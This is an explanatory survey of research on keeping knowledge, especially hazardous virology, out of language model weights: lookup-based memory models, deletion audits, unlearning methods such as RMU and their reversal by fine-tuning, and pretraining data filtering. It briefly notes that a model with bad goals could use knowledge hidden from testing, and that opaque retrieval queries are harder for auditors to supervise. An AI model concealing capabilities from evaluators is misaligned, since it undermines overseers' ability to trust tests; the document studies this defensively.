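SILO separates whole documents, which works if a licence or a topic marks a document as risky. But many facts sit inside otherwise useful text, and removing a whole document to exclude one fact would lose more than it gains. A team at Cornell University therefore tried to separate facts from the sentences around them. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) described the first version. A later version, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026), changed "Large" to "Limited" in the name.

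The method starts with the training text. Take the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769." An annotating model inserts a database lookup just before the date:

Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

Each lookup names an entity and a relation, followed by the value that the database should return. To produce these annotations cheaply, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, annotate a small sample. GPT-4o was given each whole passage, so it sometimes wrote a lookup that a reader could not have anticipated from the preceding text. The team discarded the 10% of lookups that a second model predicted least well. They trained a model with eight billion weights on the rest and used it to annotate about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. They then collected all the lookups into a database of 54.6 million facts.

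Next comes pretraining on the annotated text. The one change is that the returned values don't count towards the prediction error:

loss = −Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens)

The sum runs over every token xₜ in the text. The mask mₜ is 0 for the tokens of a returned value and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for everything else. In the example, the model is trained to write "Napoleon was born on", to open a lookup and to ask for Napoleon's birth date, but not to predict what the database returns. The mask is 1 for the date when it appears again in the sentence, but by then the model can copy it from the context, so storing it in the weights would help little.

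When the finished model needs a fact while writing, it produces the marker that opens a lookup, followed by an entity and a relation. The software pauses the model and searches for the entry closest in meaning, so "Birthday" can match "Birth Date". It then inserts the entry's value into the context, or the word "unknown" if nothing is similar enough, and the model continues writing.

Zhao and colleagues trained models with 124 to 382 million weights to look facts up, and trained an ordinary model of the same design on the same Wikipedia text to compare with each. A trusted source supported 14.0% of the individual claims in biographies written by the largest ordinary model, and 31.9% when the model used lookups. Llama 2 7B, which has about 18 times as many weights, scored 34.0%. Lookups raised accuracy on questions about obscure people and things from 22.7% to 50.8%, compared with Llama's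 29.2%. They raised accuracy on completing short factual statements from 52.0% to 58.1%.

The team also tried moving only some of the facts to the database, starting with those hardest for an ordinary model to learn. In a model with 176 million weights, accuracy in biographies rose with every increase in the share moved, from 10.1% with none to 30.6% with all of them. For facts of this kind, they found no point at which keeping the rest in the weights was better. Scores on five tests of language understanding were about the same as those of ordinary models, but both kinds scored only a little above chance. It is therefore hard to judge from models this small whether reasoning survives the loss of knowledge.

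Training the largest model to look facts up took about 1.7 times as much computation as training its ordinary counterpart, and the model took 2.2 times as long to write each token. Annotating the text took more computation than the whole of ordinary training, but it has to be done only once and would be a smaller share of the total computation for a larger model.

With the database switched off, the largest model still completed 38.5% of the factual statements correctly, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model. Some of its correct answers may be guesses. One test item begins "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", and "actor" would be a reasonable guess for a model that had never seen the name. But the annotator also misses some facts, and the model memorises those as an ordinary model would. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

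### Forgetting an invented author

If a fact is only in the database, deleting its entry should make the model forget it. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. A developer trains a model on all 200, then has to make it forget some of them, in this case ten (5%).

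TOFU compares the resulting model with one that was never trained on the ten authors. A statistical test checks whether the two models respond differently to questions about those authors. A p-value above 0.05 counts as a success because it means the test found no clear difference. A separate utility score measures how well the resulting model still answers questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

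The team took an existing Llama model with one billion weights, taught it to use lookups, and trained it on the invented authors with the answers masked. They then deleted the ten authors' entries. They compared this with negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that trains an ordinary model away from the answers it should forget. Both passed the test, with a p-value of 0.31 for deletion and 0.14 for NPO. But NPO lowered the ordinary model's utility from 0.60 to 0.45, while the lookup model's utility stayed at 0.55 after the deletion. That is slightly below the ordinary model's utility before unlearning, though the annotations change how some parts of the score are calculated. Several other unlearning methods either failed to remove the authors or left the model almost useless.

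This is good evidence that masking keeps facts out of the weights when the annotation is complete. The invented authors appeared in a small, tidy dataset that GPT-4o annotated in full. A real fact may appear on thousands of web pages in different wordings, and the model can learn it from any page where the annotator misses it. The comparison is also weak evidence of how well unlearning works on hazardous knowledge in ordinary models, which has its own literature.

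### Searching without a written query

Lookups written as an entity and a relation suit the kind of facts found in Wikipedia, but the model has to put its request into a few words, and the answer has to fit the same form. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, removes both restrictions.

In the new version, the model only produces a marker to show that a fact should come next. The software then directly uses the list of numbers the model has computed at that point as the search query. The store holds short passages copied from the training text, in no fixed format, each with its own list of numbers. The software adds the best match to the context. As before, the retrieved words don't count towards the prediction error.

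The model has to learn to produce useful queries, so Feldman and colleagues added a second term to the loss. For every masked fact, an annotating model wrote a question that the fact would answer. Training then pulls the query at the marker towards the matching question and pushes it away from the questions for other facts:

total loss = prediction loss + 0.25 × matching loss

They trained models with 135 and 360 million weights, and extended the method beyond Wikipedia to 90 billion tokens of educational web text. The table gives results for the larger model trained on web text. The ordinary model had the same design and training text but no lookups. The last column shows the lookup model with retrieval disabled. The first four rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the last row gives the percentage of claims that a trusted source supported.

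| Test | Ordinary model | With retrieval | Retrieval off |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia (TriviaQA) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| Obscure subjects (PopQA) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| Difficult factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| Completing factual statements (T-REx) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Claims in biographies (FactScore) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The lookup model's 21.7% on SimpleQA is about the same as GPT-4o mini's score and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, though both are much larger models. But SimpleQA is meant to measure knowledge stored in a model's weights, and the lookup model could retrieve facts while the other two answered from memory. Ordinary RAG also helped. Adding Wikipedia passages to the context raised the ordinary model's score from 1.3% to 15.3% and the lookup model's from 21.7% to 27.8%.

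With retrieval off, the lookup model's accuracy on trivia was half the ordinary model's, so the training did keep many facts out of the weights. The two models scored nearly the same on obscure subjects, 17.3% against 18.9%, probably because the ordinary model had learned few of those facts. The lookup model still completed a third of the factual statements. A developer who needs a specific fact to be absent can't conclude that it is from a lower average score.

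Missed annotations are a likely source of these remaining facts. Feldman and colleagues checked their annotators on 25 Wikipedia documents and found they had missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. That is an excellent result for general knowledge, but in a large collection of hazardous text it could leave thousands of facts for the model to memorise. Some questions written for the matching loss also revealed facts from elsewhere in the document, which the model could memorise too.

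The model's wrong answers usually came from retrieval errors. In a sample of 100 questions about obscure subjects, it got 45 wrong. In 32 of those cases it retrieved the wrong information, in 12 it never searched for what the question asked, and in one it had the right answer in its context but didn't use it. For example, when asked who wrote *Rage*, it retrieved Bob Woodward, who wrote a book of that name, but the question was about Jonathan Kellerman's.

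The new queries are faster than written ones but harder to supervise. An auditor can tell what the model was looking for from a log entry like "Napoleon, Birth Date", but not from the lists of numbers that make up the new queries. The auditor can still read the retrieved text and trace it to its source document. Software that had to refuse a dangerous request before searching would have less information for judging the request.

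### Facts that survive deletion

A model that still answers correctly after a fact is deleted from its database might have kept the fact in its weights, or it might have found the answer elsewhere in the database. Raeesi and Roed's *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (July 2026) separated these possibilities by asking the model each question with the database intact, then with the fact deleted, and then with the fact deleted and retrieval switched off. A correct answer with retrieval off must come from the weights or from a guess. If the model is right after the deletion only when retrieval is on, something left in the database has led it to the answer.

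They audited the released 382-million-weight version of Zhao and colleagues' model. For each fact, they deleted the main entry and every entry that stated the same fact under other names. They used the original database and twelve small ones they had built about countries, politicians and sports, and phrased the questions in six ways. Altogether they ran 12,228 comparisons.

With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time. With retrieval on, the rate depended on what else was in the database. It was 0.7% for the original database, 3.7% for small databases of plain, unambiguous facts, and 13.6% for databases to which Raeesi and Roed had added other entries leading to the same answer. In one of these, they deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, but the model retrieved another entry giving Washington as the seat of the US government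 and answered correctly.

The model's accuracy was only about 33% to 46% even before deletion. On the original database, deletion cut it from about 46% to 1%. On the databases with added entries, accuracy fell from about 33% to 14%, so the model kept a large part of its earlier accuracy on those databases.

Deletion could also produce false answers. When the entry for the US capital was deleted from another database, the model retrieved the country's largest city instead and answered New York. The software made this mistake more likely because it was set to return the closest entry even when nothing was a good match. With a stricter setting, the model would probably rebuild fewer deleted facts and make fewer such mistakes, but it would also miss some entries worded differently from its query.

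The 0.11% is hard to reconcile with tests by Zhao and colleagues, in which the same model correctly completed 38.5% of statements with its database off. The questions and scoring differed, and many of the statements were easier to guess. In the audit, a failed lookup could also return the word "unknown", and a model trained to copy whatever the database returns might continue from that word even if its weights held some trace of the answer. The audit shows that the model rarely states deleted facts in normal use. Raeesi and Roed didn't try to recover those facts by fine-tuning, which researchers often use to expose knowledge that remains in a model after unlearning.

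Their remedies are changes to the database. An operator could delete everything within a certain distance of the unwanted fact, or store all the versions of a fact as pointers to a single record. The first would also remove some harmless entries near it. If an operator hid entries from unauthorised users instead of deleting them, the entries left visible could still lead to the hidden answer, even if each looked harmless on its own.

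### Procedures, skills and tone

The lookup models all move short facts about named things out of the weights. "Napoleon, Birth Date" has one answer that fits in a database cell, but a method for growing a virus is a sequence of steps, with quantities, timings and ways to tell when something has gone wrong. Zhao and colleagues had difficulty choosing a format for anything beyond simple facts, and worried that a looser format would lead the annotating model to make facts up. The store built by Feldman and colleagues accepts any wording, but their annotators still look for the shortest passage that answers a single question. SILO's store could hold a complete laboratory protocol, but nobody checked whether the model could follow one.

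RogerDearnaley distinguishes skills from facts, and skills are harder to keep out of the weights this way. A lookup model trained on microbiology papers would still be trained on their reasoning, because only the masked passages are excluded from the loss.

For the same reason, masking does little about untrusted text. Masking a story about an AI that deceives its makers would hide the names and dates but leave the deception in the training data. SILO keeps out entire documents, which works better here, but only if somebody chooses the documents with values in mind. Min and colleagues chose theirs by licence, and they warn that the result may be more prone to toxicity and racial bias because many of the legally safe books are old.

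The experiments are also small. SILO had 1.3 billion weights, and the largest lookup model trained from scratch had 382 million. Both are far smaller than current commercial models. Larger models memorise more from fewer exposures, so they may more easily memorise any facts that the annotators miss. None of the teams tested whether a model that looks up its facts can be trained to be honest or to refuse harmful requests as reliably as an ordinary one.

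## How much knowledge can leave the weights before ability suffers?

The lookup models kept many facts out of their weights, but they were too small to show whether a capable model would still reason well without those facts. Reasoning might be a general method that works on whatever is in the context, or it might depend on remembering many facts and cases, so that a model that knew less would reason worse.

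### A core without an encyclopedia

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, takes the first view. He calls the part worth keeping the "cognitive core". In a post about it, which Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* dates to 27 June 2025, he described a race to build "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability" (quoted in *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits*). A few weeks earlier, the forum post *A Technique of Pure Reason* had predicted much the same, a "pure-reasoner model" that gets the rest through tools.

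In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy tells the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that pretraining does two unrelated things. The model picks up knowledge, and it develops the internal machinery for spotting patterns and solving problems. He would keep the machinery and remove much of the knowledge, because he thinks models rely too heavily on memory and do badly when a task departs from what is on the internet. People memorise poorly, which forces them to look for general patterns, whereas a model can recite a random string after training on it once or twice.

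Karpathy guesses that a billion weights could be enough for a core that can talk sensibly, recognize when it lacks information, and look it up. He thinks large models need their size mainly to compress a huge amount of poor web text. Better models could pick out the text that teaches thinking, and a small model could then learn from it, probably by imitating a larger one. He offers this as a forecast, without experimental evidence. He would still keep a basic curriculum in the weights and drop the esoteric facts, because a model that had to look up everything couldn't "think in your head".

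Karpathy wants cheaper and more flexible models, and his argument doesn't involve safety. A developer worried about hazardous knowledge needs to remove much less knowledge. The model can keep harmless facts, such as opera plots and the kings of England, and it can be as large as the budget allows. The cognitive core is therefore a demanding test of the same idea. If a model can lose most of its encyclopedic knowledge and still reason, losing some virology should do little harm to its abilities outside virology.

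Goedecke sets out the opposing case in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* People learn a technique from concrete examples, and can apply it more generally only after using it many times. Those examples may be "load-bearing", in which case removing them would also remove the skill. Goedecke also cites Anthropic interpretability research in which a small model, asked about dogs, activated only a pattern for "dog", while a large one also had recognisable patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning needs broad concepts, and broad concepts need many weights, a small core can't reason well however careful its training.

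The objection about size is a problem for Karpathy's billion-weight model but hardly applies to a large model that lacks only a few subjects. The objection about examples applies to both models. A model may learn to reason about how viruses spread from the same papers that a filter would remove.

### Cutting memorised text out of a finished model

Researchers can test whether reasoning depends on memory by damaging a model's memory and checking which other abilities get worse. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. They wanted to understand memorisation and reduce verbatim copying, which raises copyright and privacy problems.

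Their method relies on curvature, which is how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights are nudged in a particular direction. For a single memorised passage, curvature is high in the directions the passage depends on, because even a small nudge spoils the recitation. But each passage depends on its own directions, so a nudge that ruins one leaves most other text unaffected. When curvature is averaged over a large body of text, it is therefore low in the directions used for memorised passages. It stays high in the directions used for grammar or logic, because many texts depend on them.

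To find the flat directions, the team ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the seven-billion-weight version of OLMo-2. For each grid of weights they wanted to edit, they recorded the signals going in and the slopes of the error coming back. They extracted the main patterns in each and rewrote the grid W as a sum of small pieces, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern:

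W = Σ Cᵢⱼ · uᵢvⱼᵀ

curvature of piece (i, j) ≈ λᵢ · μⱼ

Here uᵢ is an output pattern, vⱼ is an input pattern, and Cᵢⱼ is how strongly the grid connects them. The number λᵢ measures how prominent the output pattern is in the error slopes, and μⱼ measures how prominent the input pattern is in the incoming signals. Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60% of the total and set the rest to zero. They edited only three neighbouring layers near the end of the network. They did not specify which passages to forget, though they used some known memorised text to choose the layers.

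The table shows some of the results, as percentages of correct answers or exact recitations.

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Reciting memorised historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| Trivia with the Wikipedia page supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
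| Working out true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |

Across all the tests that Merullo and colleagues grouped this way, the model kept 66–74% of its score on arithmetic-heavy maths, 74–86% on facts from memory, 93–99% on questions with a source supplied, and 95–106% on logic. The trivia results are the most useful for the proposal. Before the edit, having the Wikipedia page made almost no difference to the model's score. Afterwards, the model scored about seven points higher with the page than without it, so it could still read and use facts that it had become worse at remembering.

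The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original level, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed. Hazardous details also tend to be rare, but many harmless ones are rare too, and the edit can't separate the two.

The damage to arithmetic was less expected. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model reasoned exactly as before and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised sums like these, or it may calculate with precise machinery that few other tasks use, and the study doesn't show which. On a harder exam, subjects that involve calculation lost more than others. Chemistry fell from 16.3% to 12.0%, while biology fell only from 47.8% to 45.3% and computer science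 stayed level. A calculator could handle the arithmetic. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, which links the work to Karpathy's idea, asks whether developers could make the same edit and then train a few useful abilities back in.

These results support the view that a finished model can reason without much of what it remembers. They don't answer Goedecke's objection, because OLMo-2 had already learned to reason by training on text full of facts before the researchers removed any memories. A skill might need examples only while the model is learning it, so filtering them out of the training text is riskier for the skill than removing memories afterwards. However, Merullo and colleagues expect that further training would bring back some of the removed memories, and they don't claim to have erased anything.

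### A small model that is good at maths

Small models also provide some evidence through what they lack. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with three billion weights trained at the Chinese company Sina Weibo. Based on the model's results, the paper proposes the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, which divides abilities by the demand they place on the weights. Under this hypothesis, reasoning with checkable answers, as in mathematics and programming, uses a limited set of reusable operations: searching, checking constraints, correcting errors and combining steps. A model can compress these into a small core. Open-domain knowledge requires coverage, because each additional fact takes up some room and knowing other facts doesn't replace it.

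The first two columns of the table give scores on AIME26, a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME26 | GPQA-Diamond | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 94.3 | 70.2 | 3 billion |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 73.6 | 81.9 | 14 billion |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94.2 | 82.4 | 671 billion |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7 | 91.9 | not disclosed |

VibeThinker matched models hundreds of times its size at mathematics but trailed them in science. Phi4-Reasoning-Plus, a larger model much weaker at mathematics, beat it on the science questions by almost 12 points. Letting VibeThinker make 32 attempts at each problem and check its own claims raised its mathematics score to 97.1, which halved its errors. The same procedure raised its science score only to 72.9. Extra thinking seems to help little when a model doesn't know the relevant chemistry.

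This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to separate reasoning from knowledge, but nobody removed knowledge from VibeThinker. Xu and colleagues started from an existing model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and trained it on large numbers of worked solutions written by stronger models. Goedecke's objection would predict that a model that reasons well has learned from many examples, as this one has. Competition mathematics also draws on a fairly small and stable body of theorems, which are presumably in the weights. The model couldn't consult documents in any of the benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of the gap in science a good library of documents would close.

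### Learning a fact by training or by reading

If facts leave the weights, the model has to reason from what it reads. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave models the same invented information through finetuning or in context, and for many kinds of inference the models did better when they read it in context. Reading could still have a disadvantage, since a fact learned in training can in principle connect with everything else the model knows.

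The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on a set of documents in one condition. In the other, they left its weights unchanged and put all the documents, or a large sample of them, in its context. They then asked questions that required going a step beyond what the documents stated, and scored which of several possible answers the model gave the highest probability.

The first dataset, which came from earlier work on the "reversal curse", describes fictional celebrities. A document might identify Daphne Barrington as the director of *A Journey Through Time*, always with the name first. The test gives the description and asks for the name, with three wrong names as alternatives. The model was almost always right when the documents were in its context, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them. It did worse than guessing because it chose the names of other celebrities,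 whose descriptions had come before their names in the training set, regardless of the question. In a second dataset of nonsense comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", context had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning.

In a syllogism test, a document states that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and the model has to conclude that all troff are yomp. After fine-tuning on 69 examples of this kind, the model scored somewhat above chance, perhaps because word association sometimes leads to the right conclusion. It did much better when it read the documents in context.

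The largest dataset was a connected body of knowledge, made up of 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words replacing the real nouns, verbs and adjectives. Reading again beat fine-tuning on reversals and syllogisms, but by a smaller margin. Fine-tuning alone now managed some reversals, because a model that has learned that eagles have wings can also use that fact to infer that eagles are birds. Reading barely helped in the hardest test, where the articles stated only which larger category a category belonged to and the model had to infer everything else about it.

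Lampinen and colleagues then closed the gap by having a language model draw inferences from the documents before fine-tuning. It rephrased and reversed each sentence, and it also read each document alongside the whole dataset and wrote out what followed from them together. Fine-tuning on the original documents plus these inferences worked as well as giving the model the documents in context, and in many cases better. The original documents already implied all the added statements, but ordinary fine-tuning had not made those implications available to the fine-tuned model.

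A model can therefore use a fact well without having it in its weights, provided that the right document is in the context. A developer who closes the gap by adding inferences to the training data could spell out a dangerous conclusion that no original document stated, so it would make sense to filter the added text as well.

Reading was worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms, in a smaller version of the model with eight billion weights. The large model also did considerably worse at reading when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. The same could happen to a model that has never seen virology, because the terms in a retrieved protocol may be almost as strange to it as "glon". The open-book scores of filtered models are a more direct test of that problem.

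A study of artificial languages reached a less favourable verdict on reading. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, generated strings of symbols from invented grammars and gave them to 18 open models with up to 13 billion weights, either as training data or as examples in the context. They then took new strings, altered each by a single symbol so that it broke the grammar, and checked whether the model found the valid strings more probable. The score can be read as follows:

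score = probability that a random valid string ranks above a random invalid one

On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512. With up to 32 examples in context instead, the average for each model family was between 0.59 and 0.78. Fine-tuning also worked better in most models when the number of examples was equal, although Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B did nearly as well by reading them in context.

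The advantage disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues changed some of the grammar's rules before testing. Both methods then did about equally well, and both worked only on the language closest to the one the model had learned. Reading was also more sensitive to the symbols used. Results were worst when the same grammar was written in tokens the model had rarely seen in pretraining, which resembles the result for the celebrities with nonsense names.

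The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different abilities. Lampinen and colleagues mostly tested whether a model can use a stated fact in a new way, and a model can reason in any direction from a sentence in its context. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether a model can learn a pattern that no single example states, which repeated small changes to the weights do well. A grammar is closer to a skill than to a fact, so this fits RogerDearnaley's proposal to supply dangerous facts by retrieval and leave most skills in the weights.

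### What context can't cheaply supply

Text in the context is easy to use because the model stores it in far more detail than it stores its training data. Patel illustrated this with Llama 3 70B, an open model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its weights hold roughly 0.07 bits per training token, while its working memory holds about 320 kilobytes per token of context, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago.

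At that rate, a protocol of 10,000 tokens would take up about 3.2 gigabytes in every conversation that included it. Long contexts can also make a model less accurate. Lampinen and colleagues used only an eighth of the documents when they tested reading on their largest datasets, partly because the articles repeated one another and partly because the model made more errors as the context grew.

Search is another weak point. *Latent learning*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), trained small models from scratch and gave some of them a perfect search, which always returned at least one relevant document along with some irrelevant ones. These models could reverse facts and apply codes that training alone had left unusable. A real search engine often returns nothing relevant, and retrieval caused most of the errors that Feldman and colleagues examined in their lookup model.

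Even with perfect search, the models needed training documents in which something early in the text helped with something later, so that they could practise using context. Without such documents, they scored only about 12% on the reversals and 6% on the codes. A developer who cuts down a training set therefore has to keep documents like these, whatever their subject.

A model also has to recognise when it needs to look something up. Karpathy's core "knows that it doesn't know", but recognising a gap takes some knowledge of the subject. Suppose a doctor describes a patient's symptoms to a model whose training text never mentioned the disease responsible. The model can't search for the disease by name, and may give a more familiar diagnosis without searching. For hazardous subjects, this is a reason to leave an outline in the weights, such as which pathogens exist, what they do and why they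 are dangerous, and to move only the methods into the store.

Skills are even harder to put in a document. Lampinen and colleagues ran a preliminary test with an invented procedure for transforming formulas (for example, 35ˣ becomes x³⁵). With a handful of examples, putting them in the model's context worked better than fine-tuning on them. As the number of examples grew, fine-tuning kept improving performance, while performance with the examples in context stayed about the same.

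For some skills, neither fine-tuning nor providing material in context has worked. Patel reports that his friend Andy Matuschak tried to get models to write good prompts for spaced repetition, a way of memorising material by testing oneself at intervals. Matuschak tried examples in the context, fine-tuning and retrieval, but none produced prompts he was satisfied with. This is one person's experience, and since fine-tuning failed too, it does not support putting more into the weights. But laboratory work also relies on judgement that experts find hard to write down, so a model helping an approved virologist could retrieve a complete protocol and still be unable to recognise a failing culture.

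## Does hazardous knowledge stay out of the weights once it is filtered or unlearned?

To keep hazardous virology out of a model's weights, a developer can try to remove it from the trained model (unlearning) or cut it from the training text (filtering). Unlearning takes far less compute because it doesn't require repeating pretraining, but most unlearning methods hide knowledge instead of removing it. Filtering keeps knowledge out much more reliably, although anyone with the weights and the right documents can still teach it to the model.

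### How unlearning works

An unlearning method needs a forget set, which is text the model should lose, and usually a retain set of text it should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, so that every step makes the hazardous text less probable. This tends to damage the model's other abilities too, so developers often add ordinary training on the retain set:

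loss = −(error on the forget set) + α · (error on the retain set)

The number α controls how strongly the method protects the retained material.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains a model so that hazardous text pushes the internal activity in a few layers towards a random direction. The later layers then receive little usable information. On harmless text, training keeps the activity as it was.

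RMU appeared in 2024 alongside the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), now a standard test of hazardous knowledge. A consortium that included the Center for AI Safety, UC Berkeley and MIT wrote WMDP's 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026) lists 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), the consortium published the questions because existing tests of dangerous capabilities were private and narrow. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge, such as facts about the viruses that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

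RMU lowers a model's WMDP score and leaves most of its general ability intact. But a low score doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone.

### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, defined removal strictly and then tested for it. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and a developer makes it forget the year. If the fact is really gone, the final weights should be no different, apart from random variation in training, from what they would have been if the right answer were 1949. In the notation of information theory:

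I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the weights before unlearning, U is the unlearning procedure, and Y is the right answer. The function I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, nobody could work out the year from the unlearned weights by any method. Refusal training falls far short of this standard, since a jailbreak can get the answer out.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with an attack. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events, and made an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model unlearn all of them. They divided the questions into five groups of 157, fine-tuned the unlearned model on four groups, and tested it on the fifth. This fine-tuning can make the model answer such questions again, but it can't teach the model the facts tested in the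 fifth group. If the model gets those questions right again, the answers were still in its weights.

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The unlearning methods tested were gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. With every method, the recovery rate was at least 88% for historical dates, general exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In those tests, unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. Even when a stronger application of RMU reduced accuracy on retained questions to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates.

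The exception was a set of randomly generated birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning. Retraining recovered less than 35% after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, though RMU again left most of the information in place. Facts just learned by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. If so, tests with invented authors, such as the one Zhao and colleagues used for their lookup model, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on real virology knowledge.

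A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal either, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that retraining on some facts wouldn't restore the others. The test also doesn't work for skills, because retraining a model on half of what it knew about programming will teach it much of the other half.

### Other ways the knowledge comes back

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found the same reversibility in two other open models. They made a six-billion-weight model unlearn a collection of research abstracts and computer code. With one version of gradient ascent, its accuracy on this material fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the strength of the unlearning. One round of fine-tuning on the same text brought accuracy back to about 77%. This is weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's that unlearning only hides knowledge,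 because the fine-tuning used the unlearned text itself. But the team also found that unlearning left the model's internal activity largely unchanged. Small changes near the model's output can spoil its answers while leaving the underlying knowledge intact.

A model that performs badly after unlearning may still retain its knowledge. After a series of unlearning requests, some models failed on both the material they were meant to forget and the material they were meant to keep, but brief fine-tuning restored almost all of both. In other runs, the damage was permanent but also affected material the models were meant to keep. The researchers found just one case in which a model seemed to permanently lose the target material alone.

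Hidden knowledge can also return without an attacker. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* cites work by Doshi and Stickland in which fine-tuning on unrelated data restored it. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when the weights are compressed to four bits each, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. The explanation in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) is that unlearning can activate weights that previously did little, which then suppress the answer. The original knowledge remains in the model, and a developer who updates or compresses it may accidentally disturb the suppression.

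Knowledge hidden in the weights is a problem for alignment as well as misuse, because a model with bad goals could use it even if its answers during testing didn't reveal it.

### Filtering before training

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the reason for intervening earlier, which is that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tested earlier intervention in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, and they chose to leave out biology that could help with biological weapons.

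The full filter had two stages. The first searched every training document for key terms that a language model had listed from 24,453 biology papers, collected as a forget set for WMDP. It kept documents with fewer than two of these terms and sent the rest, around 8%, to the second stage. There, a small neural network classified each document by whether its text as a whole contained the unwanted knowledge. For example, a notice telling people to cover their coughs may mention pathogens, but the classifier should keep it. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, and the classifier needed an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model.

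The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using a strong filter, a weak filter or no filter. The strong filter discarded every document the word list caught, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more specialised text. The weak filter worked the same way in the main part but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%.

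Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also prepared a version with 1,076 questions that measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology were about the same as the unfiltered model's.

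A score near chance is good evidence that a model lacks specific facts, but it is harder to say how much less dangerous the model is as a result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a high score on WMDP's four-option chemistry questions, on which the models it compares scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, doesn't establish that a model could help anyone make a chemical weapon. A low score also doesn't establish that a model couldn't help with the planning, calculation or troubleshooting involved in making one.

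### Circuit breaking and hostile retraining

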